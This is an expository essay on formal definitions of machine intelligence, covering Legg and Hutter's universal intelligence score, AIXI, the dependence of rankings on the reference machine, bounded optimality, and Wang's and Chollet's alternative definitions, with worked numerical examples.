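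An agent can also earn a high total without improving in the everyday sense. An agent built with the best policy for this environment would earn 1.0 from the start and beat both the settler and the explorer without learning anything, unless the examiner makes an allowance for prior knowledge. Leike points out that, in a version of the score with discounting, a program could get arbitrarily close to AIXI's score by memorising what AIXI would do for enough steps, since its later actions would hardly affect the score.

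### Mistakes that can't be undone

The comparison so far assumes that exploring is safe. Suppose instead that the explorer has a probability p of breaking down permanently at the end of its 80 cycles and earning nothing more. Over 1,000 cycles its expected total is 16 + (1 − p) × 920, which exceeds the settler's 900 only if p is below about 3.9%. Even by the long-run average, exploring is worthwhile only if p is below 10%.

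In some environments an agent can't find out which actions are dangerous without trying them. Leike describes two environments that look identical at the start. In one, taking action α first leads to a reward of 0 forever, and taking β first leads to a reward of 1 forever. In the other, the results are swapped. No agent can guarantee low regret, the reward lost compared with the best policy, in both environments. Either action loses one point per step in one of them, and choosing by coin toss loses half a point per step on average in each.

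If the two environments count equally in a test, every agent has the same average score, so this pair can't distinguish a clever agent from a foolish one. But real dangers often come with some warning, and agents that notice it will score higher when the total counts every reward.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) explains that most guarantees of low regret depend on the assumption that the agent can recover from any mistake, for example because someone may reset it from time to time. That assumption is reasonable for a chess program, which can lose a million practice games with little harm, but not for a self-driving car, which can't make up for a crash by driving well afterwards.

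Whether a mistake counts as recoverable also depends on the horizon. With a discount factor of 0.95, rewards more than 100 cycles away carry less than 1% of the total weight, so damage that takes 100 cycles to repair is almost as bad as permanent damage.

Another way around the problem is to ask only whether the agent eventually does as well as it can from its current position. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, over time, the value of its policy from its current position approaches the best value still available. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) defines strong asymptotic optimality as requiring this to happen with probability 1 in every computable environment. The weak version requires it only on average over time.

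An agent can meet this standard while earning little reward. Once it has fallen into a trap where every action earns 0, it is already doing as well as it can, so it counts as optimal. The standard even gives agents a reason to enter traps, because to be optimal in every environment they have to keep exploring in case an untried action leads to something better. Leike concludes that, in environments with traps, an agent either gets caught in one or fails to be asymptotically optimal.

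AIXI, which has the highest possible universal intelligence, isn't asymptotically optimal either, so Legg and Hutter's claim that it converges to optimal performance wherever a general agent can is too strong. Leike presents a proof by Laurent Orseau that AIXI can decide its current strategy is good enough, stop exploring, and miss a later change that makes another strategy better. Leike also proves that a different agent can avoid this problem. It repeatedly picks a hypothesis about its environment at random, favouring likelier ones, and acts for a while as if it were true. In every computable environment, the average gap between this agent's value and the best value still available shrinks to zero.

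So AIXI may end up like the settler, while an agent with a lower score eventually finds the best strategy. This is consistent with Legg and Hutter's definition, which counts the reward lost while exploring. But it means the highest score doesn't guarantee the best eventual performance.

Agents can avoid some irreversible mistakes if they have help. Plaut and colleagues let an agent ask a mentor what to do in unfamiliar situations, and assume that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones. They prove that the agent's average loss compared with the mentor approaches zero, and that it asks for help less and less often.

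The guarantee can take a very long time to become useful. Judging by how the bound grows with time, halving the average loss takes 16 times as many steps if each situation is described by one number, and about four million times as many if each is described by ten. The agent's performance also depends on the mentor's, because the guarantee compares the agent with the mentor, not with the best possible policy.

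*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) considers agents that have no mentor but can decline to act. It proves two impossibility results about when caution is necessary and how much it can help. It gives a cautious algorithm whose average loss approaches zero when the situations it faces come from a fixed probability distribution.

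## Combining performance in many environments into one score

An examiner who has decided how to add up rewards can give every agent a value in every environment. To compare agents overall, the examiner then has to turn all those values into one number. Legg and Hutter do this with a weighted sum:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent's policy, and the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E. V(π, μ), which lies between 0 and 1, is the agent's expected total reward in μ, and K(μ) is the complexity of μ in bits. The total, written with the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

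### The set of environments

Legg and Hutter's "wide range of environments" is a set E that contains only computable environments, those for which a program can calculate the probability of each observation and reward after any history. They don't include every possible rule that gives these probabilities because most such rules have no finite description. No computer could run those rules as a test, and they would contain little structure for an agent to learn. The total reward in each environment in E must also never exceed 1.

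Environments in the set can still involve chance. No program can predict a typical series of coin tosses, but a very short one can output the probability of heads, which is one half. The set therefore includes the Two Coins Game, once the examiner has scaled down its rewards.

Some critics object that the real world may not be computable. Legg and Hutter reply that a computer could in principle simulate every known law of physics, including those of quantum theory. They add that even if someone discovered a law that a computer couldn't simulate, a computable approximation would still be accurate in a huge range of situations. This answer is good enough for a test, since the examiner has to run the environments on a computer anyway.

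### Why simpler environments count for more

There are infinitely many environments, so giving each the same positive weight would make the total weight infinite. Some environments therefore have to count for more than others, and Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler ones.

Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because they want agents to benefit, on average, from applying Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the observations. Many different hypotheses about its environment will fit whatever an agent has observed. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 will probably expect 10, on the hypothesis that the kth number is 2k. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same first four numbers, and then 58. An intelligence test marks 10 as correct because people generally think it rational to prefer the simplest hypothesis.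 If simple environments carry more weight, an agent that prefers simple hypotheses will tend to score well.

Complexity in this sense is different from difficulty. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, an environment has many complex relationships between actions and observations, but the reward is always the maximum. Describing this environment takes a long program, yet an agent that does nothing succeeds in it. Conversely, Go has short rules but is hard to play well.

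Legg and Hutter suggest that a problem is difficult if even its simplest good solution is complex. They weight each environment by its complexity rather than its difficulty, because Occam's razor is about choosing a model of the world, and a model can be complicated even when the best course of action is obvious. Environments that reward every agent equally add the same amount to every score, so they don't affect how agents rank.

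### Measuring complexity in bits

The formula measures complexity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A long irregular string usually has no program much shorter than itself, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string.

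Legg and Hutter number all the computable environments and measure an environment's complexity by the complexity of its number. Each additional bit of complexity halves the environment's weight. The weight is like the chance of producing a particular program by tossing a coin for each bit, which is 1/4 for a 2-bit program and 1/1,024 for a 10-bit program. The computer that runs the programs, called the reference machine, is designed so that no program it accepts is the beginning of another. This keeps the sum of all the weights at or below 1, so every agent's score lies between 0 and 1.

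No algorithm can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, so the formula defines a quantity that practical tests can only approximate.

### An example with three environments

Suppose there are only three environments: a guessing game with a complexity of 2 bits, a maze with 5 and a board game with 10. Real environments would need far longer programs. A generalist does well in the guessing game and moderately in the maze, while a specialist plays the board game perfectly but does poorly in the other two.

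| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Generalist's value | Specialist's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing game | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Maze | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Board game | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

The generalist scores 0.8/4 + 0.5/32 + 0.1/1,024, or about 0.216. The specialist scores 0.1/4 + 0.1/32 + 1.0/1,024, or about 0.029. Perfect play in the board game adds less than 0.001 to the specialist's score, because that game's weight is only 1/1,024. The guessing game has 256 times as much weight.

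Suppose a different reference machine needs only a 2-bit program for the board game but a 10-bit program for the guessing game. The agents behave as before, but the generalist now scores 0.041 and the specialist 0.253. A smaller change can also reverse the order. If the guessing game has a complexity of 6 bits and each of the others has a complexity of 5 bits, the generalist scores 0.031 and the specialist 0.036.

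### From random agents to AIXI

Legg and Hutter use the formula to rank a series of agents, starting with the lowest, which acts at random. This agent gets some reward in environments where any agent would, but it can't exploit even the simplest pattern.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played world-class chess, has a high value in one fairly complex environment and almost none elsewhere. If the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers rewrote it. Legg and Hutter therefore rank it below a very basic learner that keeps a table of the average reward that followed each action after each observation. The learner picks the action with the highest average, except for 10% of its moves, which are random.

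A longer memory should raise the score further. In one of Legg and Hutter's environments, the agent chooses "up" or "down" and earns 2⁻ᵏ in cycle k if its last two actions were different. The first possible reward comes in cycle 3, so an agent that always alternates earns 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 0.25. A learner that records the last two cycles can discover this rule, but the basic learner can't because its table leaves out its previous action. Looking ahead also helps, as in the playground slide, where only an agent that considers its next two rewards climbs on purpose.

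These comparisons are plausible but unproven. Legg and Hutter say that the basic learner beats the random agent in "almost all" environments, and the alternating game could be an exception. A random agent earns 0.125 there on average, while an agent that has settled on one action but moves randomly 10% of the time earns about 0.024. The basic learner scores higher overall only if environments like this one don't carry too much weight.

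AIXI has the highest possible score. It starts by giving every computable environment a probability in proportion to its weight in the formula. After each observation, it raises the probability of environments in which that observation was likely and lowers the rest. It then considers every possible future and picks the action with the highest expected total reward.

Suppose two environments fit everything AIXI has seen. In the 2-bit environment, going left earns the reward, and in the 5-bit environment, going right does. Their weights are 1/4 and 1/32, so AIXI gives the first a probability of 8/9 and goes left. If it earns nothing, it rules out the 2-bit environment and goes right next time.

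AIXI gets the highest score by definition. An agent's universal intelligence is its expected reward when the weights serve as the probabilities of facing each environment, and AIXI maximises that expected reward. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* states that an agent is maximally intelligent if and only if it is Bayes optimal, which means it does best on average according to a given set of starting probabilities. Another agent may still beat AIXI in a particular environment. Nobody could build AIXI, and the formula doesn't account for the computing resources an agent uses.

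### What the formula gains

The formula puts all these agents on one scale that isn't defined relative to people or other agents, so an agent's universal intelligence stays the same when a better agent appears. IQ, by contrast, compares a person with a population whose average is defined as 100. Legg and Hutter point out that this would work badly for machines, because some could outperform others by many orders of magnitude and the population would change with every advance in technology.

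The examiner also doesn't need a list of human skills. The designer of an ordinary test has to decide how much to reward verbal, visual and logical ability, and that decision partly reflects the designer's culture. Legg and Hutter rely on the theory of computation instead, because every general model of computation proposed so far has turned out to be equally powerful.

Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, point out that a single scale assumes that performance in different environments can be compared and added together. They call the belief in one universal capacity "realism" and contrast it with "pluralism", the view that there are many kinds of intelligence with no common measure. Desert ants, for example, find their way home by keeping track of the distance and direction they have walked. This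 works well on featureless ground but would fail in a forest, where it is better to steer by landmarks. Pluralists think it makes no sense to ask whether tracking distance and direction is a greater ability than steering by landmarks.

The formula's answer would depend on how much weight the desert has compared with the forest. An examiner can partly meet this objection by publishing the value for each environment as well as the total, so that readers can apply their own weights. Pluralism has a drawback too, as Oldenburg and colleagues concede, because the word "intelligent" no longer distinguishes anything if it applies to every strategy that suits its surroundings.

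Another advantage of the formula is that it is exact enough for critics to prove theorems about it. Hutter himself, working with Jan Leike, proved some of the most damaging ones. Legg and Hutter complain that some people dismissed the formula as obviously wrong without explaining why.

### Why a fixed number of bits doesn't protect a ranking

Defenders of Kolmogorov complexity often say that the choice of reference machine hardly matters. Any universal machine can run another machine's programs using a translator, so changing machines lengthens the shortest program by at most the length of the translator, which is the same for every object. A 100-bit translator makes little difference to the complexity of a billion-bit file.

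In the formula, however, complexity is an exponent. A difference of 100 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, and some environments can gain weight while others lose it. In the three-environment example, the largest change was only eight bits, but it multiplied the board game's weight by 256.

If the translators are a and b bits long in the two directions, an agent that scores more than 2^(a+b) times as high as another is guaranteed to keep its lead. With eight bits each way, its score must be more than 65,536 times as high. The generalist's score was only about 7 times as high, so its lead isn't guaranteed.

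In practice, no agent can have such a lead. If a 10-bit program describes an environment that gives the full reward whatever the agent does, every agent scores at least 1/1,024. No agent scores more than 1, so no lead can exceed 1,024 to 1. Translators with a combined length of ten bits are therefore enough to remove the guarantee, and a translator between two ordinary programming languages takes thousands of bits.

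Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the reference machine can change the relative intelligence of agents. They expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines, but they don't prove it. This dependence on the choice of machine is hard to reconcile with their statement on the next page that universal intelligence doesn't depend on any subjective criteria.

The choice of machine does less harm when the task is only to predict. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) compares a "natural" machine, on which a string of zeros is simplest, with a "gruesome" one, on which it is simpler for the zeros to turn into ones. The two machines lead to different predictions after a few zeros, but the predictions converge with enough data. If the sequence follows a computable rule, changing the machine adds only a limited number of mistakes.

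An agent may never get the data it needs, because it sees the results only of the actions it takes. If it starts with a false belief about what would happen if it turned right, and therefore never turns right, it will never learn that the belief is false.

### Machines that make AIXI fail

Leike and Hutter (2015) prove this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. A prior is the set of probabilities an agent starts with, and AIXI's prior comes from its reference machine. For any computable policy, however poor, they build a "dogmatic prior". This prior gives a high probability to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but sends the agent to "hell", where it never receives reward again, once it departs from the policy.

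As long as AIXI obeys the policy, everything it sees is equally consistent with the threat and with a normal world, so the probability it assigns to the threat being real never falls. AIXI departs from the policy only if it expects almost no reward from following it.

In a game that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, a policy that gets one bit in three right has an expected reward of about 0.33 per bit. Suppose the dogmatic prior leaves AIXI with about a 1% chance that disobeying the policy is safe. Disobedience then has an expected reward of at most about 0.01 per bit, so AIXI follows the policy and does worse than it would by guessing with a coin toss. If AIXI cared only about the next bit, the threat would have no effect and it would predict well.

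Leike and Hutter draw several conclusions about universal intelligence from such constructions:

| Reference machine | Result |
|---|---|
| A bad machine for AIXI, an ordinary one for the score | AIXI can score as close as one likes to the lowest possible score |
| An ordinary machine for AIXI, a bad one for the score | AIXI can score almost 0 while other agents score almost 1 |
| A machine chosen to suit some computable policy | That policy, even "do nothing", can score almost as high as any agent |
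| A machine that scrambles the agent's actions, for an agent with a fixed lifetime | Every policy gets the same score |

The second result needs only one special environment, where AIXI's first action leads to hell and any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. If this environment has 99.9% of the total weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while an agent that takes a different first action scores at least 0.999.

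Leike and Hutter prove that no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some. For any two policies that earn different rewards in some environment, there is an environment that rewards one of them for the first action on which they disagree, and another that rewards the other policy instead. Agents therefore can't be ranked without weighting the environments, and the weights depend on the machine.

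Leike and Hutter conclude that universal intelligence is "entirely subjective", and that AIXI is a theory of intelligence relative to a reference machine. Their proofs support the second claim better than the first, because they built their machines to produce these failures, and nobody would choose such a machine for a fair test. The proofs rule out a general guarantee that the choice of machine doesn't matter, but they don't show that two sensible machines would give different rankings of Deep Blue and a simple learner. Anyone who relies on such a ranking still has to give some reason to think that sensible machines would give the same one.

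### The no-free-lunch objection

Other critics, including Bruce Edmonds, have argued that universal intelligence is impossible because of the "no free lunch" theorems. These show that every method has the same average performance when all possible problems of certain kinds are weighted equally.

A small example shows how this works. Someone has to predict three bits, one at a time, and sees each bit after guessing it. There are eight possible sequences. One predictor expects each bit to be the same as the last, and another expects each bit to be different. Both guess 0 at the start. The table shows how many bits they get right on average:

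| Predictor | All eight sequences equally likely | 000 and 111 each have a probability of 1/4, the rest 1/12 |
|---|---|---|
| Expects no change | 1.50 | 1.83 |
| Expects a change | 1.50 | 1.17 |

Legg and Hutter reply that the theorems assume equal weights, which their formula doesn't use. This is correct. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) supports it by proving that some search methods beat others when simpler problems are more likely in the way the formula assumes, provided the search space is large enough.

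The proof uses environments in which an agent searches a long list for a single prize. A prize in first place takes few bits to describe, but on a list of a million places, at least one place takes about 19 bits or more. Environments with the prize in an easily described place get more weight, so an agent scores higher by looking in such places first. According to the paper, this advantage need not be large.

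The reply avoids the theorem's conclusion only through its choice of weights. An agent that expects patterns to continue scores well because the examiner has given more weight to environments where they do. The philosopher Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, calls it a basic lesson of machine learning that every learning method relies on assumptions that help in some circumstances and hurt in others.

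Sterkenburg also gives a short version of an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any predictor that a computer can run, one can construct a sequence by calculating the probability the predictor assigns to each possible next bit, then choosing a bit with a probability of at most one half. This sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns to predict it. If the predictor always predicts that the last bit will repeat, for example, the sequence alternates between 0 and 1. So no real program can succeed in every computable environment, although it may still earn a high weighted score.

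Legg and Hutter wondered whether a more general theorem might limit the score of computable agents. Leike's example of a program that memorises AIXI's choices shows that, with discounting, no such limit can be below AIXI's score. But that program might be impossibly large, so there could still be such a limit for programs that someone could run.

### Whether simple environments deserve the weight

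In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) welcome the attempt to define intelligence as performance in a wide range of environments but reject the appeal to Occam's razor. They find "simplicity" too vague and know of no serious reason to believe that simpler environments are more likely to be real. They point out that scientists find both simple and complex things in the world, since particles form planets and galaxies, and people form families, firms and nations.

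Kolmogorov complexity is exact once someone has chosen a reference machine, so the charge of vagueness applies to that choice and not to the measure itself. The examples from science are also weaker than they look, because the formula counts the bits in the program, and a short program can generate a very intricate world.

Their other point is harder to answer. Legg and Hutter defend Occam's razor mainly by saying that people generally consider it rational and that intelligence tests reward it. They add that the resulting probabilities "essentially solve" old problems about learning from experience. According to a summary in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), Sterkenburg disputes this kind of claim, arguing that the mathematical case for Occam's razor comes down to assuming that the world is computable.

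Any weighting with a finite sum must favour simpler environments to some extent. Only finitely many environments have a complexity below any given number of bits, and infinitely many lie above it, so the weights must shrink towards zero as complexity grows. However, they don't have to halve with each bit or be largest for the simplest environments. For example, an examiner could give most of the weight to environments of around 1,000 bits.

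*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that an agent's score depends almost entirely on its performance in environments with a complexity of at most 100 bits, although almost all environments are more complex. How much the simpler environments dominate the score depends on the machine used to measure complexity. Each additional bit halves an environment's weight but nearly doubles the number of environments, so complex environments together can still have a noticeable share of the total weight. But each complex environment has almost no effect on the score, even if a particular user cares about it.

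Dominitz and Manski prefer not to choose a prior without a credible basis. They recommend first discarding any action that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse, then choosing reasonably among the rest, though they accept that there is no single best way to do so. This is good advice when there are few possible environments. But if all computable environments are included, Leike and Hutter's result means that the first step discards no policy, so an examiner who wants a ranking still has to choose weights.

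If the weights are meant to predict which environments agents will meet, Legg and Hutter need to give evidence for them, which they haven't done. The weights could instead be a marking scheme that rewards a way of thinking Legg and Hutter value. This would not require such evidence, but the score would then reflect its designers' judgement, as the score on an ordinary intelligence test does.

### The search for a natural reference machine

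If one machine were the natural choice, the ranking would no longer depend on the examiner. Legg and Hutter suggest using a simple machine, such as one with few internal states and symbols. This would exclude many rigged machines, but several simple ones would remain.

Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines, meaning those that other machines can simulate with short programs. His approach was to imagine moving at random from machine to machine, with a move more likely if the current machine can simulate the next with a short program, and to see where the process spends most of its time. Leike and Hutter call the attempt remarkable but unsuccessful, because the proportion of time spent on each machine never stabilizes.

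Another proposal is to accept only machines that have short translators to and from some standard machine. This leaves open which machine should be the standard, and it may not exclude the bad machines. In the example with a 1% chance that disobedience is safe, a translator of about seven bits is enough to run ordinary programs on the dogmatic machine. The translator for running the dogmatic machine's programs on the standard machine has to include a description of the policy that AIXI is to obey, but the description of a policy such as "do nothing" is very short.

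*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) proposes prefixing the data with existing knowledge, in the extreme case all of science. The choice of universal machine then has little influence on predictions. This is sensible for a forecaster but protects an agent less, because under a dogmatic prior the agent expects disaster if it tries something it has never done, and past data may not contradict that expectation.

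Two papers from 2026 take more modest approaches. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* suggests that researchers agree on a machine, much as people who can't communicate may pick the same obvious meeting place. Researchers could still write programs in their preferred languages by adding an interpreter. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* offers a partial test for natural machines instead of naming one. If a class of machines has properties that make it good for learning from experience, it can't allow arbitrary weights.

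If laboratories agreed on a reference machine, their scores would be comparable. But the choice of machine, unlike the choice of a unit of length, can change the order in which agents are ranked. Until someone proves that a class of reasonable machines gives the same rankings, an examiner should name the machine used and check whether the order stays the same on a few others.

### How researchers use the measure in 2025 and 2026

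Researchers still refer to the formula often, but mostly as an ideal. *From AGI to ASI*, which the formula's two inventors wrote with twelve colleagues, uses the score to support the idea that intelligence forms a continuum, with human-level AI at one point, AI that outperforms large groups of experts further along, and AIXI at the end. The report gives no score for any of these and calls its use of the measure "not literal".

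The report also considers the objection that including all computable tasks is too broad. An examiner could keep only tasks of present or future human interest, but this strict limit would invalidate many of the proofs that AIXI is optimal. A gentler method is to choose a reference machine on which the interesting tasks have short programs. This deliberately uses the score's dependence on the machine, but gives up some of the independence from human concerns that the formula was meant to provide. The report concedes that the choice of machine may be more than a "theoretical nuisance" in practice.

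Work on AIXI also acknowledges the negative results. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* accepts that a bad prior can prevent AIXI from ever learning to act optimally. Wyeth and Hutter call AIXI a "nearly parameter-free" description of general intelligence. It still requires a choice of reference machine and discounting method.

Others keep part of the formula and replace the rest. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) keeps Kolmogorov complexity but drops goals, and aims to measure the computing capacity that makes achieving them possible. Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, objects that programs that generate images or videos often have no clear environment, goal or reward. Ng defines intelligence as the ability to produce new examples of a concept from given ones. The concept could be, for example, pictures in the style of a particular film studio,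 or behaviour that earns high reward.

An examiner could answer Ng by treating a request for a picture as the observation, the picture as the action and a judge's mark as the reward. The formula would then apply, but the score would depend on the judge's taste as well as on the reference machine.

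## Allowing for computation, prior knowledge and experience

Legg and Hutter's formula measures only the reward an agent earns, not the resources used to earn it. Two chess programs that win equally often get the same score at chess, even if one runs on a phone and the other fills a data centre, or if one practised for a day before the test and the other for the equivalent of a thousand years.

Some researchers think that differences in computation, prior knowledge and experience should affect how intelligent we call an agent. They disagree about which resources to count and whether efficiency is part of intelligence or a separate quality.

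### Bounded rationality

Economists have long modelled people and firms as perfectly rational, always choosing the option with the highest expected utility. The economist Herbert Simon objected that real people and firms have limited time and ability to deliberate. He proposed studying "bounded rationality", or choosing well within those limits.

Simon worked mainly on "satisficing", in which an agent sets an aspiration level and takes the first option that reaches it. A tenant might accept the first flat that costs under $1,500 a month and is within half an hour of work. This is often sensible, because looking at all the others takes weeks and the best one may be only slightly better.

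The rule doesn't specify where the tenant should set the aspiration level. Russell and Subramanian write in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that the best level could be calculated for certain problems, but that Simon's work did not lead to a general method for designing agents. The calculations adjusted the aspiration level and left the rest of the agent's design fixed.

### The best program for a given machine

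Russell and Subramanian, writing in 1995, wanted a standard that a real machine could meet. They compared four:

| Standard | What the agent must do | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | Take the best action at every instant, given what it has observed | Choosing takes time, so no agent can do this outside trivial environments |
| Calculative rationality | Eventually find the action that was best when it began to think | The answer may come far too late |
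| Metalevel rationality | Find the best combination of thinking and acting for each decision | Deciding what to think about also takes time |
| Bounded optimality | Run the program that does best on its machine | Finding that program may be very hard |

A calculatively rational chess program would find the right move in every position, but it could still be useless because it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and lose on time.

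Perfect rationality and bounded optimality differ in what the designer may choose from:

Perfect rationality: f* = argmax V(f, E), over all policies f

Bounded optimality: l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that machine M can run

Here E is a set of environments with a probability for each, V is the expected utility, and "argmax" means the choice that makes V largest. V(l, M, E) is the expected utility of what the agent actually does when machine M runs program l. It includes any harm from delay, because the environment keeps changing while the program computes. In Legg and Hutter's framework, by contrast, the agent and the environment take turns, so an agent could compute for a century before each move without losing any reward.

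The second formula always has a solution if the machine's memory is finite. Russell and Subramanian's example is a personal computer with 8 megabytes of program memory, playing grandmasters under tournament rules. Its memory holds about 67 million bits, so there are about 2 to the power of 67 million possible programs. Because that number is finite, at least one program has the best expected score, although nobody knows which.

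For simpler tasks, they could prove which program was best. One was sorting mail, where the program has to read a handwritten postcode and send the envelope to the right bin before the next envelope arrives. They showed how to combine several reading procedures into the best sequence, given the speed and accuracy of each.

A program can fail strict bounded optimality by wasting a single step, so Russell and Subramanian also define a looser version. A program meets the looser version if some fixed increase in its machine's speed would let it match every rival running on the original machine, however complex the environments become.

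Under this version, one program can handle many kinds of time pressure. The program runs a procedure designed for a one-second deadline, then one for two seconds, then four, and so on, and gives its best answer when time runs out. If the true deadline is t seconds, the program has to reach a procedure designed for less than 2t seconds, and running every procedure up to and including that one takes less than 4t. So a machine four times as fast makes up for not knowing the deadline, provided each procedure is the best for its own deadline.

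### When to stop thinking

For tasks with a fixed penalty per second, Russell and Subramanian proved that, in their simple class of machines, the best program is the one with the highest answer quality minus time penalty. Suppose that thinking for t seconds gives an answer of quality 1 − 2⁻ᵗ, so each second halves the remaining error, and that the penalty is 0.1 per second. The quality minus the penalty is then 1 − 2⁻ᵗ − 0.1t.

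| Seconds of thought | Quality of answer | Cost of time | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| 2.8 | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Each second of thinking subtracts 0.1 from the total. The first second improves the answer by 0.5, so it raises the total, but the fourth improves it by only about 0.06, so it lowers the total. The best time to stop is after about 2.8 seconds, when the rate of improvement, 2⁻ᵗ × ln 2, has fallen to 0.1 per second.

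A satisficing agent with an aspiration level of 0.86 would stop at the right moment, but one with a level of 0.99 would need 6.6 seconds and end up with only 0.33.

An agent could also calculate when to stop thinking. If that took one second, its best net result would fall to 0.48, less than the 0.55 it would get by always thinking for two seconds. Bounded optimality avoids this problem with metalevel rationality by comparing whole programs, so a program with a crude built-in rule can rank highest.

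Now consider a second machine that thinks twice as fast. Its best program stops after 1.9 seconds and nets 0.74. Suppose it has a worse program, which always thinks for 4.2 seconds and nets 0.58. The slower machine with its best program also nets 0.58, so the two agents earn equal reward:

| Program | Net result on slow machine | Net result on fast machine |
|---|---|---|
| Always thinks for 2.8 seconds | 0.58 | 0.70 |
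| Always thinks for 4.2 seconds | 0.53 | 0.58 |

If intelligence is reward, the slow machine with the first program and the fast machine with the second are equally intelligent, even though the first program is better on either machine. Someone buying a complete system should compare the rewards, while an engineer deciding which program to keep should run both on the same hardware. Bounded optimality helps the engineer, but it doesn't rank agents that run on different machines.

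### Scarcity as part of the definition

Wang, an AI researcher, defines intelligence as a system's capacity to adapt to its environment when its knowledge and resources are insufficient. Bounded optimality still applies to a very powerful machine, because that machine has a best program, but under Wang's definition an agent that has all the knowledge and resources it needs isn't showing intelligence. An example is a tic-tac-toe program that stores the best reply to every position and has time to look it up. AIXI doesn't qualify as intelligent either, because its computing power is unlimited.

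This fits the common view that people show intelligence when they have to improvise. But the definition includes little about how well the improvising has to work. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a published reply to Wang, suggests giving success at tasks a slightly larger role, which would bring the definition closer to how people talk about animals and human experts.

The definition also doesn't provide a score. Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that things can be comparable without being measurable, because some pairs may have no ranking or there may be no natural unit. Suppose one student scores 80 on an exam after ten hours of study and another scores 90 after a thousand. If both marks and hours matter, we can't rank the students without deciding how many marks an hour is worth. A student who scored 90 after ten hours would rank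 above both.

In *Getting Clarity by Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Monett and Lewis (2018) surveyed opinion on competing definitions, and Wang's ranked first. *State of AI at the dawn of 2021*, a post from Wang's own research project, OpenNARS, reports that the survey had 567 participants and that some of them objected to the resource constraint.

The result shows that many people who work on AI find the idea reasonable, but it is weaker evidence that Wang is right. The survey's invitation, CPS-VO's *Research survey "Defining (machine) Intelligence"*, addressed professionals from many sectors, so not all respondents were specialists in intelligence.

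The 303 respondents to a later survey, *Research Community Perspectives* (2025), broadly agreed on generalisation, adaptability and reasoning as criteria for intelligence, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *What Defines Intelligence?*. The first two are close to Wang's and to Legg and Hutter's ideas of intelligence, but none of the three criteria covers limited resources.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

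In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) criticizes tests of skill because developers can make a system as skilled as they like at a known task by building in knowledge or supplying more training data. OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Within days of the public getting access to it, players who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it.

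People tend to read skill as a sign of intelligence because nobody is born knowing chess. A person who plays well must have learned, and someone who can learn chess can probably learn many other things. That inference fails for a program whose engineers wrote the chess into it. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how much the tasks require it to generalise. In simplified form, the formula is:

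Intelligence = average over tasks of [value of task × skill reached × G / (P + E)]

The three letters all refer to the shortest program that performs the task well enough, measured in bits:

- P, for priors, is the share of that program's information that the system has at the start.
- E, for experience, is the relevant new information that the system receives in training, as a multiple of the program's length. A slow learner that needs the same lesson many times accumulates more of it.
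- G, for generalisation difficulty, is the share still missing after combining what the system knew at the start with the shortest program that handles the training examples perfectly.

Suppose that three systems reach the same skill at a task whose shortest solution is 1,000 bits long, and that the skill and the task's value both equal 1. The first two start with 100 of those bits and the third with 900.

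| System | P | E | G | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Slow learner | 0.1 | 4.9 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| System with most of the solution built in | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A test of final performance alone would rank them equal. Legg and Hutter's total would separate the first two if the examiner counted the reward they lost while learning, but the third would score highest because it has the least to learn.

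Chollet illustrates generalisation with points on a line. A system learns that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true", then has to classify −0.1, which is also "true". The short rule "true if above zero" fits both training points but misclassifies the new one. A longer program that stores the training points and copies the label of the nearest one classifies it correctly. Chollet concludes that a system that always produces the simplest rule fitting its data can do well only where no real generalisation is needed. This conflicts with Legg and Hutter's trust in Occam's razor, though less than it seems, because AIXI gives longer hypotheses less weight but doesn't discard them, and Chollet chose the example so that the short rule would fail.

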